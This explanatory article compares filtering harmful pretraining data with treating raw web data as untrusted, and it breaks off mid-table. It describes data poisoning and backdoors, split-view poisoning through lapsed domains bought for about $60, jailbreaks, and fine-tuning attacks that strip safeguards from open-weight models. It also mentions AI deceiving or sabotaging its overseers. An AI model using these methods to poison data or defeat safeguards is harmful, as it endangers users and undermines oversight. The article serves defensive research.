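# Filtering Unsafe Training Data or Treating Raw Data as Untrusted

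## How training data is collected, filtered and corrupted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text from a very large dataset. Image generators learn in a similar way from pictures and their captions. The data a model learns from is called its corpus. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, the units of text a language model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. Most of a corpus comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. There is far too much text for people to read before training starts, so developers use software to filter it, and the model learns from what remains.

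### From web page to training text

An ordinary web page might contain a gardening blog's post about tomato blight, an advertisement and readers' comments. It will most likely reach an AI developer through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. About once a month, Common Crawl copies a large part of the web and gives the copies away. The November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content, according to Common Crawl, and the whole archive holds more than 300 billion pages. Common Crawl deliberately does not curate the archive, and the Mozilla Foundation (2024) pointed out that AI developers therefore train on filtered versions of it.

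Developers filter data differently in the details, but *FLUX* (2026), a paper on processing web data, calls the core design of existing pipelines "largely homogeneous". *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes one of the best-documented pipelines and gives a count of documents at almost every step.

The Olmo team started with 104 Common Crawl releases, up to the end of 2024, containing 252.6 billion documents. A program first stripped out each page's code and menus and kept the running text, often including comments. The team then used simple rules to remove pages that came from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or internal repetition, or contained stock spam phrases. They used a small language classifier to keep only English pages. These steps cut the pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion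 documents.

Much of the remaining text was duplicated, because the crawler revisits pages and other sites repost them. Removing exact duplicates cut the number of remaining documents by 67%, and removing near-duplicates cut the rest by 23%. A last pass removed repeated passages, such as headers and footers, and left 9.7 billion documents. If five gardening sites had copied the blight post and changed only the page header, one copy would remain.

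Next, a classifier scored each document for quality. The team trained it to distinguish good examples (mostly chatbot conversations and answers to "explain it simply" questions) from a sample of general web text, so "quality" here means something like "reads like a helpful answer". The team then used these scores and a topic classifier to sort the web pool into 24 topics with 20 quality tiers each.

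The last step before training is mixing, in which developers decide how much of each kind of text the model will see. The Olmo team trained many very small models on different blends and used the results to predict which blend would do best on a set of test tasks. The blend they predicted would do best had much more science and software text than the web naturally contains. The team also dropped the weakest documents and repeated the best ones, up to seven times. The finished mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic PDFs, computer code and mathematical pages. It included about 3.15 billion web documents, roughly one in eighty of those the team started with.

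Pipelines differ in whether they remove duplicates or apply blocklists first. The one in *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact duplicates near the start, which cuts 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies its blocklist of spam and adult sites, which leaves 39.1 billion.

Olmo 3's corpus is small by current standards. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports 30 trillion tokens of pretraining data, and the two versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 used 32 and 33 trillion, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Reading 30 trillion tokens at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take a person about 170,000 years. The raw data is even larger before filtering. Willison (2026) quotes Microsoft's account of one round of filtering that cut the corpus from 1.2 trillion pages to 794 billion.

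### Filtering for quality and filtering for safety

Almost none of these steps target harmful content. In Olmo 3's main account of its web data, the blocklist is the only filter that targets unwanted subject matter rather than bad or useless text, and it covers only spam and adult sites. (The academic PDFs also went through a privacy filter, which removed 4.9% of them.) *FLUX* sorts undesirable web data into noise and "semantically weak content". A clear guide to credit card fraud fits neither category, and a classifier that rewards clear explanations would probably score it highly.

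Most steps in most pipelines filter for quality rather than safety, but some developers also filter for harm. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) includes a classifier for sensitive content and scores every document for safety, as well as for qualities such as grammar and factual accuracy. Microsoft AI runs its entire corpus through safety and privacy filters before training and excludes sources that violate the company's responsible AI policies.

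*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) examines how much harmful material web datasets contain. It takes a million pages each from Common Crawl and from C4 and FineWeb, two widely used datasets filtered from it. It uses GPT-4o to label each page in five areas: hate and violence, ideological harm (mainly misinformation and bias), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. Pages that promote or enable a harm count as toxic, while those that only discuss it, such as a news report on a riot or a clinic's advice on eating disorders, count as topical.

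| Source | Toxic, all areas | Toxic, sexual | Toxic, self-inflicted harm | Topical, all areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 10.6% |

If the 4.1% still holds, the November 2026 crawl alone contains about 90 million toxic pages. FineWeb's toxic share is almost the same as the raw crawl's, even though its makers had filtered it for quality and for hateful and sexual keywords. The share of toxic sexual pages fell by more than half, but the share of pages promoting self-inflicted harm (mostly extreme dieting, but also suicidal thoughts) nearly doubled. Because these are shares, not totals, FineWeb need not contain more self-harm pages than the crawl it came from. Mendu and colleagues attribute the rise in topical pages to quality filters, which remove shopping sites and so leave proportionally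 more news, health and law. Something similar may have happened with self-harm, since diet blogs are written in prose and so are more likely than shopping pages to pass a quality filter.

### Recall and precision

The percentages in the table come from a classifier, and classifiers make two kinds of mistakes. Suppose a corpus of 1,000 documents contains 40 bad ones, and a filter removes 50 documents, 32 of them bad. The 8 bad documents it misses are false negatives, and the 18 harmless documents it removes are false positives. Recall is the share of the bad documents that the filter removes, here 32 out of 40, or 80%. Precision is the share of the removed documents that are bad, here 32 out of 50, or 64%.

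Developers can miss fewer bad documents if they accept removing more harmless ones, or the reverse. Many filters score each document and remove everything above a threshold, and Anthropic describes tuning that threshold to get different balances of safety and usefulness. In the example, a stricter setting might remove 150 documents, including 38 of the 40 bad ones and 112 harmless ones. In a corpus of a billion documents with the same proportion of bad ones, a filter with 80% recall would miss 8 million bad documents.

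Mendu and colleagues tested their labelling method on 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand. For toxic pages overall, it had a precision of 87% and a recall of 79%. Recall was only 61% for hate and violence, partly because reporting a hateful remark looks a lot like making one. Harmful material was also much more common in the test pages than it is on the web, and precision tends to fall when harmful pages are rare, because there are more harmless pages to mislabel. The figures in the table are best treated as rough estimates that apply only to English.

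### Four kinds of bad data

The label "toxic" covers only part of what people mean by unsafe training data. The term can mean at least four things, and the dispute over filtering has a different answer for each.

Offensive or illegal content is the most familiar kind of unsafe training data. A mild example is a forum thread in which supporters of one football club abuse supporters of another. The harm is in the text itself, which gives a classifier something to detect. People disagree about how much harmful content classifiers miss and how much ordinary writing about abuse they remove by mistake.

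Dual-use knowledge has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. A lock-picking lesson is a mild example, and developers worry more about fields like virology and computer security. Anthropic treats it as an open question how far a filter can separate harmful from legitimate uses of general scientific information. Even if a filter finds all the right pages, people can still disagree about what else the model loses when they are removed and whether it could later regain the dangerous knowledge.

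Data poisoning means planting data in a corpus to change how a model trained on it behaves. For example, someone might post a comment under the blight post praising one French car maker over another, intending future language models to train on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used Citroën and Renault as one of their test pairs. They estimate that an attempt to plant such a comment on a randomly chosen web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the finished corpus, counting the many pages that don't take comments. They also cite earlier work in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Unlike the abusive football supporters, a poisoner cares whether a filter catches the text and can test it against publicly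 released filters beforehand, so filtering poisoned data is a matter of security as much as accuracy.

Data can look innocent but carry an unwanted trait. Suppose a developer tunes a model to be fond of owls, then has it write long lists of numbers that never mention owls. If a second model trained on those lists also becomes fond of owls, the data carried a trait that no reader would have found in it. A filter that judges text by its content would miss it too, so the developer would have to consider where the data came from. Model-written text is now common in training data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* lists large-scale synthetic data among its four main sources. Microsoft AI uses none in pretraining and tries to remove what its crawler picks up, though its stated aim is a model that learns from human knowledge instead of imitating other models.

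### The two main positions

Few authors hold either of the two main positions in pure form. The first favours pretraining data filtering, in which developers find harmful data and remove or mask it before the model learns from it. *Deep Ignorance*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, explains the reasoning with the example that someone who gets past a model's refusals still gains little if the model never learned how bombs are built.

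The other position is that no filter can guarantee that a corpus of this size is safe, so developers should treat raw data as untrusted (possibly harmful or tampered with), whatever checks it has passed. On this view, they should manage the risk through provenance records (where data came from, when it was collected and how it was processed), audits of datasets and finished models, and disclosure to outsiders.

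## The case for filtering before training

Developers usually try to stop a chatbot from sharing dangerous knowledge by training it to withhold what it has already learned. Supporters of filtering argue that developers should remove dangerous material before training instead, because people can easily undo safeguards added to a finished model.

### Why later safeguards are brittle

The most familiar safeguard is refusal training, in which developers teach a finished model to decline certain requests. Many also run separate classifiers that block harmful questions and answers. Neither measure removes what the model learned in pretraining. A model that refuses to explain lock-picking could still explain it, and users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that make it do so. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua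 Bengio, models became harder to attack during 2025, but skilled attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

Unlearning is more ambitious. Developers take a trained model and train it further to perform badly on one subject while keeping everything else. In practice the knowledge tends to survive. EleutherAI quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, mostly adds a thin "wrapper" around what the model can already do. More fine-tuning on a related task soon strips the wrapper off. In earlier studies, attackers consistently undid safeguards of this kind within several hundred fine-tuning steps, and often far fewer. (A step is one small adjustment of the model's parameters after it has processed a batch of text.)

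The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and fix what goes wrong. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies. Anyone running a downloaded model can also switch off its classifiers, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

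Users can even wear down a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune the model on common, harmless datasets. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI.

Supporters of filtering conclude that the safest course is never to teach the model the dangerous material. Casper and O'Brien's review cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. Someone who wants a filtered model to know the missing subject has to find the data and teach it from scratch. Filtering should therefore make models more tamper-resistant, meaning that restoring the missing capability takes much more additional training.

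EleutherAI tested this with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance*, came out in August 2025 and later appeared at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Earlier public experiments on filtering for safety had used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and subjected them to much lighter attacks.

### A harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge

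Researchers can't openly publish a test of how well a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so EleutherAI used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test written by specialists. It covers knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to the dangerous kind. One question is about which viral vectors are good at carrying genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapy researcher would need to know. The test comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects, as examples of what a filter should remove, and 66,360 on general biology, as examples of what it should keep.

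WMDP-Bio is a proxy for a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. A low score suggests that the model lacks background knowledge a weapon-maker would need. Helping might also require the model to interpret images or use software tools, so a high score doesn't show that it could help.

Another fault of the test is that a model can answer many of its questions correctly without knowing any biology. Each question has four options, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. EleutherAI gave three other language models the options without the questions, and they scored between 50% and 55%. Filtering can remove a model's knowledge of viruses but not its ability to guess answers from the options, so even a perfect filter might look ineffective on the original test.

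EleutherAI therefore made two cleaner versions. For the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, they presented each answer separately, measured the probability the model assigned to it as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and took the most probable answer as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the 1,273 questions (it fails for those with options like "all of the above"). The unfiltered model's score fell from 53% on the original test to 43% on the first version and 36% on the second.

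### How the filter worked

The first of the filter's two stages was a blocklist of 6,178 scientific terms. EleutherAI used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, to extract specialised terms from 15,231 of the WMDP papers and check that each was relevant to biological risk. EleutherAI kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in those papers rather than the general biology ones. The list still included fairly ordinary scientific terms, such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". A document with fewer than two of the terms went straight into the corpus. The gardening blog's post about tomato blight would almost certainly pass this stage, but a lecture on vaccine manufacture might not.

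Checking documents against the blocklist takes very little compute, and about 92% of the pretraining documents needed no further check. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist had 98% recall but only 44% precision.

The second stage was meant to keep some of the harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. EleutherAI ran the flagged documents through ModernBERT, a small language model it had fine-tuned as a classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples. Almost all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but dangerous knowledge can also appear in other forms, so EleutherAI had a language model rewrite many of the papers as lectures, articles and exams. EleutherAI removed a document if the classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% chance of containing the target knowledge.

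EleutherAI compared two main versions of the filter. The first phase of training used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material, including academic papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer data. The "strong filter" used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, which came to 8.42% of documents in the first phase (about 35 million) and 9.36% in the second. Despite its name, the "weak filter" was just as strict in the first phase, which held most of the training data. In the second phase, it used the classifier to restore some flagged documents and removed 4.96%.

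Running both stages on all the data would have added 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model, and the weak filter added 0.61%. Most of that extra computation came from using Llama to prepare the blocklist and the training examples.

EleutherAI trained the models from scratch with identical settings. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, with a little of the filtered data repeated to keep the token count the same. Any difference between two models should therefore come from the filtering or from random variation between runs. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining runs, which helps explain why so few groups outside the large companies do experiments like this. The models are small by current standards, and Microsoft AI's corpus is more than fifty times as large as theirs.

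### What the filtered models knew

The table gives EleutherAI's scores before anyone tampered with the models. A model that guessed would score about 25% on either biology test. MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, and the last column averages the MMLU score with scores from three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, no options shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
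|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages on all data | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

Without seeing the answer options, all the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, the unfiltered model beat guessing by 18 points and the weak-filter model beat it by 9, so the weak filter removed only about half of the advantage. The remaining advantage may be partly real knowledge that got past the filter and partly exam technique that the cleaning missed.

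The filtered models might also have known the biology but scored lower because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions. EleutherAI tested this by fine-tuning the unfiltered and weak-filter models on nearly 99,000 such questions, with biology-related ones filtered out. Both models gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten.

Filtering barely changed the general scores. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the weak filter lowered it by almost nothing. The weakly filtered model's higher average comes mainly from one reading test, on which it scored 54% and the unfiltered model scored 47%. That gap is more likely to come from variation between training runs than from removing virology data.

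This is surprising because the filters removed so much harmless text. Even the more careful classifier stage discarded a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by Covid-19 and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. EleutherAI concluded that filtering too little is a more common danger than filtering too much. That is a fair reading of these benchmarks, though EleutherAI also warned that removing so much data might change a model in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure.

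On these tests alone, filtering did no better than the best safeguards added after training. EleutherAI compared it with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the version without options. The two methods differed much more once EleutherAI tampered with the models.

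### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

In the main attack, EleutherAI tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been filtered out of their training data. It fine-tuned each model on the WMDP papers, the body of research the test questions came from, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. None of the earlier studies it reviewed had used more than 3,000 steps.

The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models' scores also rose, but they were still noticeably below the unfiltered model's at the end of the attack. EleutherAI describes this as more than ten times the resistance that the best later safeguards provide.

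They then repeated the attack with Wikipedia articles instead of biology papers, to represent the harmless fine-tuning that many organisations do. Circuit breaking's protection broke down even though the articles had nothing to do with biological threats, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. This is probably the best evidence for the supporters' argument, because it is what one would expect if circuit breaking only hides knowledge, which fine-tuning on unrelated text can uncover, and filtering keeps the model from learning it at all.

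Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which is not much of an obstacle. EleutherAI admits that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. It claims only "resistance", not "robustness", against an attacker with plenty of good data.

EleutherAI argues that filtering is useful in practice because the fine-tuning data an attacker would need is hard to get. Creating the WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000, and EleutherAI suggests that collecting good fine-tuning data could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. But EleutherAI also says that nobody understands well how much data an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be. If a small amount of low-quality data would be enough, filtering loses most of its practical benefit.

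### When the model can look the answer up

Filtering failed when the prompt contained the information the model needed. EleutherAI had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on each question with and without the abstract that contained the answer. The models trained on filtered data did little better than guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they had it.

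This matters because many current AI systems can search the web. EleutherAI replies that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. That seems right for an expert, but a novice might find a paper but not understand it. The experiment doesn't show how much a filtered model would help that novice, because EleutherAI designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract.

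Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. Adding it to a filtered model gave the benefits of both. The combination also did better against prompts containing 16 worked examples and against direct interference with the model's internal activity. But when EleutherAI fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, none of the defences worked, including the combined one.

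The same weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. EleutherAI suggests that such a company could train a model without dual-use knowledge and connect it to a specialised database only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers.

EleutherAI also tried teaching models false information, reasoning that being confidently wrong might protect better than ignorance. They had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways, one with mistakes that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one so scrambled with school-level cell biology that it was close to nonsense. They then added the rewritten papers to the last phase of training.

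Training on the false papers didn't work. The models were slightly slower to relearn the real material on multiple-choice questions, but on the other tests the false papers did not help and often raised the models' scores. EleutherAI's best guess is that the papers made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to guess better. They also suspect that the models formed no false beliefs because the errors were made one document at a time and were not consistent across documents.

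### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to work better on some kinds of content than others. EleutherAI ran similar attacks on 1.7-billion-parameter models from an earlier project by Maini and colleagues, who had filtered out toxic and harmful text in general. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was much easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt.

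EleutherAI's explanation is that models learn facts and behaviour differently. Detailed knowledge of a virus comes from a few documents, and a model can't guess it from the rest. Rudeness, or a willingness to go along with a bad request, needs no precise information, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere in the data. This is still a hypothesis, and the experiment behind it used small models. Casper and colleagues reach a similar view from a wider set of studies. Filtering out a whole field of science or engineering appears to give lasting protection, while filtering for toxicity or very narrow scientific topics does not. They leave open what happens with subjects like computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

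### Anthropic's smaller effect

In the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in which Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Their headline result was a 33% relative reduction in harmful capabilities, with no significant loss elsewhere.

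The test behind the 33% figure was again multiple choice, with questions from the WMDP family, and the model's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 percentage points above chance and the filtered model 5.8. Filtering removed 2.9 of those 8.7 points, or a third. Subtracting the chance score is a reasonable way to measure lost knowledge, but a reader who saw only "33%" might well imagine a drop larger than 2.9 percentage points.

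By the same calculation, EleutherAI's weak filter removed about 50% of the above-chance score on the cleaned multiple-choice test and 84% on the version without options. The comparison is rough because the models, questions and subjects all differed. The Anthropic model also scored only 33.7% without filtering, which is lower than the 46% that someone could get on the biology questions by always choosing the longest answer. Its unfiltered score was so close to chance that it is hard to tell whether Anthropic's filter was weak or the test had too little room to show the filter's effect.

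Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of classifier for the filter, from matching names on a list to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document against a written policy. The prompted Claude classifier did best on their test documents, scoring 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model, which had scored 0.94, for the main scan.

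Chen and colleagues also tried adding Claude, the best classifier, as a second step after the small one, but this made the result worse. The small classifier alone produced the 33% reduction, while the model trained on data filtered by both did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the test documents were the cause, because Claude had written them and they may not have looked much like real web pages. A filter's score on such documents may therefore be a poor guide to how well it filters a real corpus.

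Filtering didn't significantly lower scores for prose, code, MMLU or ordinary chemistry and biology, though the mathematics results were noisy. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge, so their experiment supports only the claim that filtering keeps some knowledge out. *Deep Ignorance* provided the evidence that the knowledge then stays out.

They also suggested that developers could go beyond weapons information and remove papers describing how an AI system might deceive its overseers or sabotage their work, in the hope that a model would then be less able and less inclined to do so. If EleutherAI is right about facts and behaviour, this should reduce the ability more than the inclination.

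### Who supports filtering now

Filtering has become part of mainstream safety advice since 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it an effective way to prevent some unwanted capabilities and a promising way to protect open-weight models from tampering.

A meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 led to a consensus on AI safety research. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. They described careful curation and filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model after release. They also proposed that competing developers share filters for material such as bioweapon protocols, because no developer gains from having it in a corpus. But they warned that filtering experiments are expensive and error-prone, and that researchers don't yet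 know which capabilities filtering works for. The consensus is not fully independent evidence for filtering, because Stephen Casper, who co-led *Deep Ignorance*, was one of its three lead writers.

Developers have also adopted filtering. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI stated in the documentation for its gpt-oss models that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's own tests as evidence that the filtering was ineffective, and complain that developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to work out why.

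Other researchers have tried to improve on removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out a subject and also actively suppressed it during pretraining.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) still lists strict filtering among the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, and notes that some developers have cited it to justify releasing a model's weights. The institute's own experiment gives those developers some reason for caution, because about $80 of computing time was enough to undo the filtering of specialised protein models (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026).

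Kyle O'Brien, the other co-leader of *Deep Ignorance*, worries about how companies are using filtering. He argues that it is not enough on its own for open-weight models, because attackers can still fine-tune them on the removed material or put it in the prompt. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models become more capable, and he wants open-weight developers to invest now in other ways to make their models resist tampering.

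## The case for treating raw data as untrusted

O'Brien worries about what attackers can do even after a filter works. Other researchers doubt that a developer can ever know that a filter has worked, so they argue for treating web data as untrusted even after filtering.

### What "untrusted" means in security

Security specialists call data untrusted when it comes from a source the system's owner doesn't control. The label describes the source, and most untrusted data is harmless. Antivirus software may find nothing wrong with an email attachment, but a careful company still won't open it on its payroll computer, because the software detects only what its makers thought to look for.

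"Zero trust" applies the same caution to whole networks. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, explains that older network defences treated everything behind the firewall as safe, while a zero trust network keeps checking every user and device.

Training data is harder to handle safely than an email attachment. A company can open an attachment on an isolated machine, but a developer can't isolate a model from the documents it trains on, because training mixes the influence of every document into the same parameters. A developer who doesn't trust the data therefore needs records from before training, tests afterwards, and a way to trace and undo harm.

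Suppose that a year after a chatbot is trained, users notice it steering them towards one French car maker. With good records, the developer could look up, rather than guess, which pages praised that company, when the crawler collected them and which filters they passed. It could then drop those pages from the next corpus and test any other model trained on them.

Repairing the model itself is harder. Vasilios Mavroudis, a security researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, told Fortune (2025) about preliminary evidence that further training on clean, curated data weakens the effects of earlier data. This may not be enough to remove a backdoor. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026) that in one experiment, a backdoor planted in pretraining survived clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a developer who can't remove a planted behaviour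 may have to restart the training run, at ruinous cost.

### Datasheets and documentation debt

Part of this view comes from researchers who weren't thinking about attackers. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, which first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues pointed out that electronics makers supply even simple components with a datasheet describing their performance and intended use. Machine-learning datasets had no equivalent. The paper proposed questions for dataset makers to answer, including why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, what they removed, which uses they advise against and who will maintain it.

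Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that developers who collect text faster than they can document it build up a "documentation debt", and the dataset eventually becomes too large to document afterwards. Nobody can then tell whose views it over-represents, and people harmed by the resulting model have little evidence to cite. They advised developers to budget for documentation from the start and to collect only as much text as they can document.

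Taken literally, that advice would rule out almost every current language model. Software can log the address and date of every page in a 30-trillion-token corpus, but it can't establish who wrote each page or whether they would object to its inclusion. Banerjee and Aarne still call for records but drop the limit on corpus size.

Good documentation also doesn't protect against tampering. An accurate datasheet describes what the makers of a dataset saw when they collected it, but someone who downloads the dataset later may get different data.

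### Sixty dollars' worth of lapsed web addresses

Researchers have studied data poisoning since at least 2012, but most of their work assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten popular image datasets and found that an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could change the data in all of them.

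Most large image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of including the images. LAION-400M, for example, consists of about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, because distributing the pictures would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. People who train on it download the pictures from the original sites, perhaps years after the makers of the list did. By then some site owners have stopped paying for their domain names, and whoever buys a lapsed name can put any picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and its user see different pictures.

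In LAION-400M, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% were. Even new datasets had expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released in August 2022, anyone with $1,000 could have bought control of 0.1% of its images. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, would have cost $60 a year.

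To test whether such small shares mattered, the researchers altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. They chose 20 pictures as targets and replaced 1,000 images for each one, or 0.00025% of the dataset. For ten targets, they tried to make the model mistake the picture for an unrelated object, and succeeded six times. For the other ten, all harmless pictures, they tried to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion treat the picture as indecent, and succeeded nine times.

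They also bought six lapsed domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and returned an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Snapshots of text have a related weakness. Developers who train on Wikipedia use snapshots that it publishes on a regular schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but any vandalism present when a page is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. Without editing anything, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker who timed their edits well could have got them into the snapshot copies of 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They thought bans and limits on rapid editing would keep any real attack well below those figures.

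Both weaknesses have partial remedies. Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply its trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. The researchers estimated that this would catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% if the delay were five minutes.

For image lists, the remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anything in the file changes. The maker of the dataset publishes a hash beside each address, and the user's software discards any picture that doesn't match. The maintainers of six of the datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted them.

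Checking hashes stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. Sites routinely resize, crop and recompress images, and these harmless edits change the hash just as sabotage does. The makers of LAION-400M made the check optional. According to Carlini and colleagues, many users would prioritize a model's accuracy over its security.

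The conference reviewers who accepted the paper complained that its attack worked only where standard protections were missing, and so exposed no fundamental flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those protections, and that three more had come out without hashes since they first posted the paper. Both points seem fair. The split-view problem comes from neglect, and developers could fix it if they accepted the loss of data, but Common Crawl's problem is harder to fix.

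### Why Common Crawl has no clean copy

A hash can show that a file is the same one the dataset's maker collected, but not that the file was harmless then. For an image list, Carlini and colleagues could treat the maker's original download as a trusted reference. Common Crawl has no such reference, because nobody has examined its pages and no editor is watching for malicious changes. Even a complete rewrite of a page doesn't indicate an attack, because legitimate changes can be just as large. Carlini and colleagues conclude that any judgement about which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best".

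They suggest that developers might accept a claim or a captioned picture only if it appears on many sites. An attacker would then have to corrupt many sites instead of one. But sites copy each other. If five gardening sites reposted the blight post, one author's mistake would look like five independent confirmations. A developer would also have to count the copies before the pipeline deleted them as duplicates.

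People who use web datasets trust the maker to give everyone the same list of pages, the download software to fetch those pages correctly, and every website to serve the same page it served before. Carlini and colleagues propose public logs that would let users at least check that they all received the same data.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* found no sign that anyone had used split-view poisoning. In CC3M, only one domain had both a new owner and different pictures, and the owner was using it for adverts. The paper found none in LAION-400M.

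### Four approaches, with filtering inside one of them

Banerjee and Aarne offer a fuller plan for protecting the integrity of AI systems, meaning their freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. They think foreign governments are the most likely attackers, but they also worry about dishonest employees, including executives. They recommend combining four approaches because they don't expect any one of them to be enough.

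| Approach | Where it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure security | The systems that store and process data and models | Tamper-resistant storage; several people's approval for any change to a dataset |
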